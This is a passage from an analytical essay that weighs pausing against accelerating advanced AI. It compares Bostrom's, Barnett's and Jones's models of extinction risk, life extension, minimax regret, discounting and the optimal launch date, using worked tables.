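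Barnett thinks this concern is real but fairly weak. He points to falling birth rates, to politics focused mostly on the living, and to a survey in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. In a separate exchange with the critic, Bostrom said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. The critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over decades or centuries. Bostrom replied that they spend much less on those than on their present citizens, and leave later generations large debts.

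Concern of this kind adds only a limited amount to the loss from catastrophe, because it counts for only as much as concerned people would sacrifice. If the average person would give up an eighth of their remaining life to ensure that humanity survives them, the regret of launching ten years too early rises from 1,099 to about 1,240. This strengthens the case for a pause but does not make the loss astronomical.

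### Small weights for future people

Many people would reject both views as stated because they think future people matter, but less than people who are already alive. Let w be the weight of a year of a future person's life relative to a year of life for someone alive now. In the million-year example, the regret of launching ten years too early is 1,099 + 999,990w, and the regret of an unnecessary pause is 301 + 10w.

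The same weight, w, determines how much safer a pause must make AI to match the expected value of an immediate launch. If an immediate launch has a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.7 × (1,400 + 1,000,000w). A ten-year pause that cuts the risk by c has an expected value of about 8.8 + (0.7 + c) × (1,090 + 999,990w). The last column gives the value of c at which the two expected values are equal.

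| Weight of a future person's year | Regret of launching ten years too early | Regret of an unnecessary pause | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,099 | 301 | 19 |
| 1/1,000 | 2,099 | 301 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 11,099 | 301 | 1.9 |
| 1/10 | 101,098 | 302 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1,001,089 | 311 | 0.02 |

The pause must remove nearly two thirds of the risk if future people get no weight, and about a sixteenth if they get a weight of one hundredth. The first figure is probably too high because it uses Bostrom's constant hazard, which exaggerates deaths over ten years. With the rising death rate, the 19 points fall to about 6.

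Doubting predictions of a long future for humanity can have nearly the same effect as giving future people a low moral weight. Someone who gives future people full weight but expects humanity to last only another thousand years would get almost the same results as someone who expects a million years and gives them a weight of one thousandth.

A weight can also express doubt about which moral view is correct. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord study a method that weights the value each theory assigns to an outcome by the probability that the theory is true. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the recommendations of the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. This holds even for someone who thinks the total view is probably wrong. They find the same for critical-level views, which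 count an extra life as an improvement only if its well-being is above a set level.

A low weight on future people can make a difference in the million-year example, but Bostrom's future is far larger. Even his conservative version, with 10^23 biological people at a time, would contain about 10^22 life-years per person now alive if it lasted a billion years. The weight would have to be below about 10^-19 for the loss to future people to be smaller than the loss to present people. Barnett objects to any morality in which eight billion living people count for almost nothing, and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous.

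One way to avoid that result is to limit the influence of each view instead of the weight of each person. Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral views bargain, and the number of delegates need not depend on how many lives a view counts. Delegates for the impersonal view would care a great deal about the risk of catastrophe and hardly at all about a few years' delay. Delegates for the person-affecting view would want a short delay, and both groups would want it to end. They could probably agree on a brief pause with a fixed end date if researchers could make AI much safer in that time.

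## Whether a bounded gain can outweigh a catastrophe

Even someone who counts only people alive today may think that a catastrophe must matter more than any forgone benefit, because AI can make people only so much better off, while a catastrophe would take everything they have. This argument treats three claims as one: the gain is finite, its value has a ceiling, and the ceiling is too low for the gain to match the loss.

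A finite gain can be larger than the loss. In the base table, success adds 1,360 years to the average life, while someone who would otherwise never have had advanced AI loses only 40 years in a catastrophe. The gain can also be larger when the value of a life has a ceiling. If life today is worth 6 on some scale and the best possible life is worth 600, the possible gain is 99 times the loss. But if the best possible life is worth 7, nobody can gain more than 1, and anyone who dies loses 6. Only a low ceiling like this makes the loss larger than every possible gain, and even then a small enough risk may be worth taking.

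The ceiling on the gain depends on what AI would give people. There are good reasons to think the ceiling is low for wealth, but they don't apply to extra years of life.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that people can run for as many years as they like. Each year it runs, it raises everyone's consumption by about 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. When people switch it off, growth stops and consumption stays at the level it has reached. If growth is g and the yearly risk is δ, after T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. He chose 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt and calls the risk figures "completely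 made up".

The best time to stop depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Americans' willingness to pay for small reductions in their risk of death implies that a life is worth around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption.

Running the AI for another year therefore carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth 6, an expected loss of 0.06, and raises consumption by 10 percent, a gain of 0.10. The gain is larger, so people should continue. But as they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, because there is more to enjoy and an extra dollar matters less. They should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years' consumption, which is 10 in this example.

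How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's consumption is 1 and life today is worth 6, the value of a year at consumption c is

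- 6 + log c at a curvature of 1
- 7 − 1/c at a curvature of 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) at a curvature of 3

| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

With logarithmic utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2 or 3, they should stop running the AI within five years. These risks are the totals people run if they stop at the best moment, not risks they should accept for just any gain. If the risk doubles to 2 percent a year, the loss from running the AI for the first year is 0.12, which already exceeds the gain of 0.10, so nobody should switch it on, whatever the curvature.

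At a curvature of 2, stopping at the best moment hardly makes people better off. The value of a year rises from 6 to 6.36, but its expected value is 6.08 after allowing for the 4 percent risk. A slight underestimate of the danger would wipe out that improvement of about 1.4 percent.

The answer also depends on how rich people already are. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from a higher income and should therefore accept more risk. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want the AI to run for about eleven years, at a total risk of 11 percent. But the formula gives life a negative value below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that billions of people would be better off dead. It is therefore unfit for deciding how much risk people should accept.

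The people who build AI may also feel differently about risk than everyone else. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says entrepreneurs who tolerate a lot of risk may take gambles the average person would refuse.

### The ceiling on the value of wealth

At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however large c becomes. Economists call this bounded utility. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year from 6 to 7, so never building AI forgoes at most 1 for each year of life, while extinction loses 6.

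This result requires a low ceiling on utility. Every curvature above 1 produces a ceiling, and in Jones's model the distance from today's life to the ceiling is 1/(curvature − 1). At a curvature of 1.1 that distance is 10, so the possible gain from wealth is larger than the 6 that people lose by dying. The loss is larger than the possible gain only if the curvature is above about 1.17. Jones points out that much of economics uses values above 1, and he finds the implications of lower ones unappealing. With logarithmic utility, where the curvature is 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite wealth.

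The upper limit on the gain is an extrapolation, though. What people pay for seat belts and safer jobs shows roughly how much they value their lives now, but we can infer little from it about how they would value being a thousand times richer, when they might be able to buy things that nobody can buy today.

The effect on regret is easiest to see if AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't extend their lives. Suppose the average person has 40 years left in any case, and count each year at today's standard of living as one life-year. A year of unlimited wealth then counts as seven sixths of a life-year. With a ten-year pause and Bostrom's constant hazard, the regrets are:

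| Regret if AI brings wealth but no longer life (life-years per person) | Safe now | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 45.2 | 40 | 45.2 |
| Ten-year pause, then build | 1.5 | 0 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Never build | 6.7 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.7 |

Never building is now the best option under minimax regret, although it was the worst in the base table. The pause forgoes only 1.5 life-years if AI is safe now, but it ranks second because the developers launch after ten years even if the AI can never be safe. If a perfect test led them to abandon a lethal system, the pause's largest regret would fall to 1.5 life-years, and it would be the best option. A low limit on AI's benefits is therefore a strong argument against building AI now, but it supports a permanent halt over a pause only if nobody can tell whether the AI is safe.

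If success would make every future year k times as good, people maximizing expected value should accept the gamble when the chance of survival is above 1/k. With unlimited wealth at a curvature of 2, k is 7/6, so the chance of survival must be above 6/7. The break-even risk is therefore one in seven, or about 14 percent.

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result holds for any discount rate, any pattern of population growth, and any later risk of extinction that the choice doesn't affect. These change the total value of the future, but they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The result applies only to a choice between taking the gamble at once and never taking it, and only if success makes every later year better by the same factor.

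Ord finds it disconcerting that, under the 1/k rule, a 90 percent chance of extinction would be worth accepting for a technology that could make life ten times better. He answers that there may be a less risky way to get the technology. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but it would be a bad deal if a nearby shop sold bottles for a dollar. People who worry about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, an option the 1/k rule leaves out.

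*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a set of conference slides, calculates how much people should pay to reduce the danger. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Jones ran ten million simulations in which the risk before any spending was between 0 and 2 percent and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. On average, the best amount to spend was about 8 percent of a year's output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures count only the interests of people alive now, so they imply that even a selfish person should give up a lot of income for a modest reduction in risk. Delaying becoming richer is one way of giving up income.

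### Longer lives

Jones's second model also allows for AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the yearly chance of death either stays the same or halves. The risk of extinction arises only once, when people first use the technology, and the table gives the highest such risk that people should accept.

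| Curvature | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When the utility function has a curvature of 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24 points. At a curvature of 3, longer life accounts for nearly all of the acceptable risk.

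In this calculation, infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7.1 percent, half of the one in seven from the simpler calculation. The figure is lower because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would make people much richer without AI, so AI would add less to what they would have had anyway. Cures are counted the same way, so a pause forgoes only those that people wouldn't have had anyway.

If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk is close to 25 percent at all the higher curvatures. Jones discounts future years by a net 1 percent a year. Adding the 1 percent annual chance of dying gives a total of 2 percent, which makes a person's remaining life worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at full value. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5 percent and raises the value to 66.7 years. People should give up the shorter life for a chance at the longer one if that chance is above 50/66.7, or 75 percent,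 so they should accept a risk of up to 25 percent. Greater wealth raises the acceptable risk by a few more percentage points.

Longer life has this effect because, in Jones's phrase, it is "in the same units" as the danger. A ceiling on how good a year can be doesn't limit how many years people have. Someone who avoids cancer gains years of life, which is also what a victim of AI loses, and for an individual only the total chance of dying matters. Jones told the Stanford institute that the size of the effect surprised him. He also cautioned that his results are not predictions or recommendations.

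But treating the two dangers as the same is questionable. If a tenth of the population dies, the survivors can still have children, but nobody can after extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that they should then accept less risk than his table suggests. In a study of impatience, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that having children can partly or fully protect people against the risk of their own deaths, depending on the assumptions, but that nothing comparable protects them against extinction. This difference matters little on the person-affecting view, since a child born later doesn't replace the years its parent loses. On the impersonal view, it means that a cure for cancer can't offset an equal chance of extinction.

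### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom's estimate of the acceptable risk is much higher than any in Jones's last two rows because he expects a much larger gain in lifespan. If the choice is between building AI now and never building it, and the chance that it kills everyone is p, building it gives an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. Never building it gives 40. Building gives more if

p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.971

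so the break-even risk is about 97 percent. If life after success is also better, the threshold is higher still. If q0 and q1 are the quality of a year before and after success, the break-even risk is 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0), with the same mortality hazards m0 and m1 as in the base table.

| Remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
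| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

With a gain of only 20 years, the threshold falls to one in three. Bostrom takes this as evidence that even modest success would justify a fairly high risk. But the 97 percent depends heavily on a cure for ageing. Without one, most of the acceptable risk in the second row has to come from a better quality of life.

Wealth alone could not make life ten times better if the ceiling is as low as Jones's model implies. At a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth makes a year of life only 7/6 as good as it is now, which raises the threshold for a 60-year life from 33 to 43 percent. Even with logarithmic utility, people would have to be about 400 times richer for life to be twice as good. Bostrom could reply that quality includes much more than consumption, such as freedom from pain and illness. That is reasonable for someone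 in chronic pain, but it is harder to believe that a healthy, fairly contented person's life could become ten times better, and it is unclear what that would mean.

The 97 percent threshold also depends on valuing the last of the 1,400 years as much as the first. Bostrom doubts that people value years this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even with $10,000 added. He uses health economists' estimates of how quickly extra years lose value to set a curvature of 0.15, 0.26 or 0.35. At 0.26, the value of x years is proportional to x^0.74, so doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

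If everyone would get exactly the average number of years and didn't discount later ones, the middle value lowers the threshold from 97 to 93 percent for a 1,400-year life and from 33 to 26 percent for a 60-year life. The effect on timing is small too. In one of Bostrom's examples, an immediate launch has a 50 percent risk, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and life after success is twice as good. With a yearly discount rate of 3 percent, the best launch date is 6.7 years away if extra years keep their full value and 8.4 years away if they lose value at the middle rate.

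Bostrom also tries a function that puts a ceiling on the value of years, which a curvature of 0.26 doesn't do. The value of x years is (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, where κ is about 0.004, so it never exceeds 1/κ, or 250. He applies the function to discounted years, but applying it to undiscounted ones shows that a ceiling alone doesn't settle whether the gain can outweigh the catastrophe. Forty years are then worth 37 and 1,400 years are worth 249. Someone who never gets AI forgoes 212 and someone who dies loses 37, so the break-even risk is still 85 percent.

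People can test whether they value the loss more than the gain by asking whether they would give up the 40 years they expect for a coin flip between 1,400 healthy years and immediate death. Those who would refuse value going from 40 to 1,400 years less than they value their 40 years. Refusing is consistent with a curvature of about 0.8 or more, over twice the highest value Bostrom uses. Many people would probably refuse. The health economists' estimates are weak evidence against that valuation, since those studies concerned realistic lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve continues for another thousand years.

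### Why a larger prize does not favour speed

The comparison so far has been between building AI now and never building it. But if a pause is possible and would make the AI safe, a catastrophe from building now deprives people of both the lives they have and the cures they would have received after the pause.

Let V be the value of a successful launch today, and let D be what people lose through the delay if the AI was safe all along. A successful launch after the pause is worth V − D. A catastrophe today is worth 0. The regrets are:

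| Regret | AI is safe now | AI is safe only after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | V − D |
| Pause, then build | D | 0 |

Pausing has the smaller maximum regret if D is less than V − D, or equivalently, if D is less than half of V. Under this half rule, if a pause would make a lethal AI safe, pausing is better under minimax regret as long as the delay loses less than half the value of success.

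In the base example V is 1,400, so the loss from delay must be less than 700. The loss from a pause of t years is 1,360 × (1 − e^(−t/40)), which reaches 700 when t is about 29 years. The ten-year pause loses 301, well below the limit. Under the more realistic assumption that the death rate starts at 0.75 percent and rises as people age, the longest pause that stays within the limit is about 41 years.

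Under the half rule, the enormous benefits that accelerationists often stress hardly help their case. If success gave everyone a million years instead of 1,400, the limit would only fall from 29 years to 28. A larger prize increases both the loss from waiting and the loss from destroying the prize. The limit depends on the share of the value lost to the delay, and for very long lives this is almost exactly the share of people who die during the pause. With a constant risk of death, half the population would be dead after 28 years.

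A pause of any length passes the test if the possible gain is smaller than what people already have. Suppose AI would bring unlimited wealth but no extra years of life. Success would then be worth 46.7 life-years, and even a permanent delay would forgo only 6.7 of them, far less than half.

The never-safe column doesn't change the result in the base example. Its regrets, 40 for building now and 31 for the ten-year pause, are much smaller than the ones that determine the result.

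The weak point is the assumption that a pause would make AI safe. Suppose that if AI isn't safe yet, ten years of research have only a chance q of making it safe. The pause then gives people about 9 + 1,090q life-years on average, while building now gives 0. If the pause is also better than never building, the regret from building now is that full 9 + 1,090q. This regret exceeds the 301 life-years lost to an unnecessary pause if q is above about 27 percent. Under minimax regret, someone who gives the research a one-in-three chance of success should therefore still pause. Barnett, who doubts that delay makes AI much safer, might put the chance lower.

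### Expected value and minimax regret on the same numbers

For a choice between two options, one simple formula connects minimax regret with expected value. Let A be the regret from not building if AI is safe, and let B be the regret from building if it isn't. If the probability of danger is p, the expected regrets are (1 − p) × A and p × B. They are equal when

p = A/(A + B)

which is the break-even risk. Under minimax regret, people should build if A is larger than B, and that happens exactly when the break-even risk is above 50 percent.

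| Choice | A | B | Best under minimax regret | Break-even risk for expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now or never, unlimited wealth only | 6.7 | 40 | Never build | 14% |
| Build now or never, 60 years of life | 20 | 40 | Never build | 33% |
| Build now or never, 1,400 years of life | 1,360 | 40 | Build now | 97% |
| Build now or after a ten-year pause that works | 301 | 1,099 | Pause | 21% |

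In each row, minimax regret therefore leads to the same choice as expected value does if AI is assumed to be as likely to be dangerous as safe. The half rule can be interpreted the same way. With even odds, building now gives V/2 on average and pausing gives V − D, so pausing is better if D is less than half of V. In these simple cases, people who use minimax regret to avoid guessing a probability act as though they had guessed 50 percent.

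Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would build now in all four rows if they maximised expected value, but in only one under minimax regret. Minimax regret can also favour building when expected value does not, although many people would expect it to be a cautious rule. Suppose someone is 98 percent sure that AI would kill everyone, and no pause is possible. Building gives 28 years of life on average and never building gives 40. Under minimax regret they should still build and accept almost certain death, because never building could mean missing 1,360 years, while building could mean losing only 40.

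Under both methods, pausing is better than building now if the risk is above 21 percent. With the more realistic death rate, the loss from an unnecessary ten-year pause falls from 301 to 112, and the break-even risk falls to 8 percent. People who think the risk is at least that high, and that ten years of research would remove it, don't need to decide which method is right.

### Far-fetched gains and losses

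Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, a state that almost nobody expects can decide the result. Suppose AI would bring unlimited wealth but would not lengthen lives, and the chance that it kills everyone is one in a million. Building it would shorten people's lives by about 20 minutes on average and give them a benefit equivalent to 6.7 years of life. Never building is still best under minimax regret, because the regret of 40 years if AI kills everyone counts the same whether the chance is one in a million or one in two.

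A far-fetched gain can have the opposite effect. If we add a column to the base table in which AI is safe now and gives everyone a million years of life, the ten-year pause has a regret of about 221,000 in that column, while the largest regret from building now is still 1,099. Building now becomes the best option by a wide margin, only because someone has imagined a better outcome.

This second reversal depends on imagining the million years in only one state. If AI could bring a million years when it is safe now, it could presumably bring them after ten years' work too. Adding a column for that case gives building now a regret of about 779,000, and the pause is best again, as the half rule implies. Anyone who adds an extreme gain to a regret table should add it wherever the AI could eventually be safe. Even then, in a choice between building now and never building, a large enough imaginary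 gain always favours building.

A ceiling on value gives more protection. If the value of extra years can never exceed 250, as in Bostrom's exponential function, the value of a million years exceeds that of 1,400 years by less than 1. Imagining still longer lives has no effect on the decision. But a ceiling doesn't prevent an unlikely catastrophe from deciding the result, because the table already counts death as the loss of an ordinary life. Savage's condition, that the states that decide the result must not be close to incredible, would exclude the one-in-a-million catastrophe. But it requires a judgement about probability, which users of the rule hoped to avoid.

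Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a method that keeps probabilities but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement by its probability, but a cautious person can use a smaller weight, such as the square of the probability. If AI has a 70 percent chance of being safe, the gain from success then gets a weight of 49 percent instead of 70. Buchak objects to precautionary rules that consider only the worst case, since every policy carries some risk of harm. Her method considers every outcome, and a good enough outcome can make up for a bad one.

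Squaring the probability lowers all four break-even risks in the last table. The risk falls from 14 to 7 percent for unlimited wealth, from 33 to 18 percent for a 60-year life, from 97 to 83 percent for a 1,400-year life, and from 21 to 11 percent for a ten-year pause that works. Very unlikely gains also lose most of their weight. A one-in-a-million chance of a million years adds about one year to the expected value of building AI, but only about half a minute when the probability is squared.

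Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, and that differences between them matter most when people face a gamble only once. Launching a superintelligence is an extreme example. She argues that anyone setting a policy for people whose attitudes are unknown should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She developed the argument for climate policy, where most of the people at risk are not yet born, but a developer doesn't know how eight billion living people feel about risk either. At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, someone who maximises expected life-years would launch now even if a ten-year pause were certain to make the AI safe, while someone cautious enough to square the probabilities would wait.

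## How long a delay is worth, and how time preference changes it

Most of the tables so far assume a pause of ten years, but a government could choose two years or thirty. A longer pause gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but more people die before it ends. The best length depends on how quickly the risk of catastrophe falls, how quickly people die, and how much less people value later years.

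### Barnett's exchange rates

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett would trade a one-year delay for ten points less extinction risk, but not a ten-year delay for one point. Both answers follow from comparing the share of people who die waiting with the risk that the pause removes. Suppose launching now has a risk p of killing everyone, a pause cuts that risk by c, and a share s of people die waiting. The pause gives the average person a better chance of living to see a successful launch if

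(1 − s) × (1 − p + c) > 1 − p

When the risk is low, c has to be slightly larger than s. At the earlier death rate, which rises with age, Barnett's one-year delay gains ten points of safety while about 0.75 percent of people die, and his ten-year delay gains one point while 8.7 percent die.

Both of his examples are far from the point where the answer changes. As calculated earlier, a ten-year pause has to cut a 30 percent risk by about 6 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting the years people live during the pause. If the risk is 80 percent, a cut of just over 1 point is enough, because most of the people who die during the pause would otherwise have died in the launch.

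A pause can at best eliminate the risk, so someone who thinks the risk is very low, as Barnett does, can justify only a short one. If the risk is 1 percent, a pause of more than about 17 months would be too long even if it were certain to make AI perfectly safe.

### Bostrom's timing model

Barnett compares one delay with none. Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life. He assumes that safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, so that a launch after t years has a risk of p0 × e^(−rt). A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. Expected life-years are then

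(1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt)) / m1

which is the earlier formula for the payoff of a pause, with the long life multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds.

The best date comes when another year of waiting would gain exactly as much as it would lose. If we measure everything as a share of the 1,400-year life, waiting at a rate of one year lowers the risk by r × p. It also gives people an ordinary year of life, which is worth 1/1,400, or m1. Against this, a share m0 of people die, and each of them loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. The gain and the loss are equal when

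r × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p)

People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The time this takes is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. With Bostrom's mortality hazard of 2.5 percent, people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent, which takes about 8 months. Waiting that long raises life expectancy only from 1,120 years to about 1,121, so the exact date hardly matters to them.

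The death rate matters far more. In this example, replacing Bostrom's hazard with the actual share of people who die each year, 0.75 percent, lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The rising death rate fits people now alive better, and it gives a best delay of 8.4 years and a risk at launch of about 8 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 20%, constant 2.5% death rate | Risk starts at 20%, rising death rate | Risk starts at 50%, constant 2.5% death rate | Risk starts at 50%, rising death rate |
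|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7.7 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 8.4 years | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 10 months | 1.1 years | 1 year | 1.3 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, researchers remove most of the danger within a year or two, and there is little left to wait for. When it is very slow, people die faster than the risk falls. The longest delays come in between, and mostly when the risk starts very high. At a starting risk of 95 percent and Bostrom's death rate, the best delay is 17 years if the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, 31 years if it falls by 1 percent, and 5 years if it falls by half. (Bostrom's own table has 14 years in place of 31, a misprint that a reader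 found by recalculating it.)

The same reader, replying to Bostrom, tested how much the launch dates depend on people caring only about their own lifespans. In the first example, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations should wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Life expectancy falls so slowly as the launch is delayed that even modest concern for anything else a safer launch would protect can add years to the pause.

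Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021), in which the downside of waiting is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch in the same example is after 29 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1 percent.

In Bostrom's version of the model, a government that repeated the calculation every year would not keep postponing the launch forever, because the best date is when the risk reaches a fixed level, and the risk keeps falling however often anyone recalculates. But the date does move a little if the model has death rates rise with age. The 8.4-year delay is best for people alive today, who will be older by then. A government in 2035 would be deciding for a population that included the children born since, with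 a death rate still near 0.75 percent. It would want to wait another three years, until the risk was about 6 percent.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to be fairly slow until AI of roughly human-level generality exists, because researchers can't yet study the system they need to make safe. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns.

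In one of his examples, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. After that, it falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on. The first two periods together roughly halve the remaining risk in 16 months. The best pause after the system arrives lasts about 9 months if the risk today is 20 percent, 16 months if it is 50 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent.

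Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could make the system arrive sooner. If it would otherwise be twenty years away and the risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best course is to build it at once and then pause for 16 months. This is why he prefers moving quickly at first and pausing late.

These pause lengths depend largely on the schedule of progress he assumed. Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when progress slows in his examples. He gives sensible reasons for expecting a burst of progress, but nobody has measured one, and a burst that lasted five years would justify a much longer pause.

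A late pause also means living with a dangerous system for longer. Gan separates the danger of making models more capable, which stops during a pause, from the danger of having the existing models around, which continues. In Gan's model, another month of waiting is worthwhile if the protection it adds later exceeds the exposure to existing models during that month. If that exposure starts at 1 percentage point a month and research lowers it at a rate of 10 percent a month, a year's pause adds about 7 points of exposure instead of 12. The exposure falls faster if the company gives more of its computing power to safety research, so a pause with little research is worth less and is also more dangerous.

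If developers can test the system, they don't have to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom models a decision-maker who thinks the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. The developers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. They can then launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one example, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15 to 17 percent, because the developers don't wait as long to launch systems that keep passing. In both examples, testing makes people better off on average, provided that whoever is in charge will postpone the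 launch after a failure.

### Discounting later years of life

So far, a year of life has counted the same whenever someone lives it. With time preference, a later year counts for less. Bostrom keeps this separate from the chance of dying before reaching that year, which the mortality hazards already include. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life counts for about half as much if it is 23 years away and about a twentieth as much if it is a century away.

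Discounting removes most of the advantage of a very long life. If d is the discount rate, a life with mortality hazard m0 is worth 1/(m0 + d), and one with hazard m1 is worth 1/(m1 + d). At 3 percent, the 40 years people now expect are worth 18.2 years, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only 32.6. For a choice between building now and never building, the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. With the rising death rate, it falls further, to about 35 percent, because more of the ordinary 40 years then come early, when they count most.

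One might expect impatient people to want AI sooner, but if it would only lengthen their lives, they should want it later. The best delay becomes

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r + d) / (m0 − m1)]

In the example with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. With the rising death rate, the same discount rate raises the best delay from 8.4 years to 10.

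A delay postpones both possible results of the launch. An impatient person dislikes waiting for a success but prefers to put off a fatal failure. Discounting also shrinks the value of the centuries they hope to gain, so the ordinary year they live in the meantime matters more by comparison. Together, these effects make each year of waiting worth an extra d × p. Discounting therefore changes the best launch date in the same way as faster safety progress would if the risk itself were unaffected.

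The effect can reverse if AI also makes life better, because impatient people mind each year they spend without the improvement. In the same example, if a year after success is twice as good as a year now, a 3 percent discount rate cuts the best delay from about 6 months to zero.

| Yearly discount rate | Break-even risk, now or never, same quality of life | Best delay, same quality of life | Break-even risk, now or never, life twice as good | Best delay, life twice as good |
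|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 8 months | 99% | 6 months |
| 1.5% | 61% | 1.7 years | 80% | none |
| 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 72% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 3.8 years | 66% | none |

A time preference rate of about 0.5 percent is enough to remove the 6-month delay. With the rising death rate, a 3 percent time preference rate shortens the worthwhile delay from 8.1 years to 2.2.

If a year after success is q times as good as a year now, discounting shortens the best delay when q is greater than 1 + (m0 − m1)/r. With Bostrom's death rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, q must be above 1.23. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, unlimited wealth makes a year only 7/6 (about 1.17) times as good as it is now, so wealth alone would not be enough. But at a death rate of 0.75 percent, an improvement of about 6 percent is enough, because fewer people die waiting and discounting accounts for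 a larger part of the loss from delay.

A higher discount rate favors an earlier launch only for people who expect a large enough improvement in their lives, though Bostrom writes that people with higher rates should, other things being equal, prefer to launch earlier. The improvement has to be much larger when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, q, the quality of life after success relative to life now, must be above 3.4. At that rate of progress, with a starting risk of 80 percent and life twice as good after success, the best delay is about 13 years without discounting and 27 years with a 3 percent discount rate.

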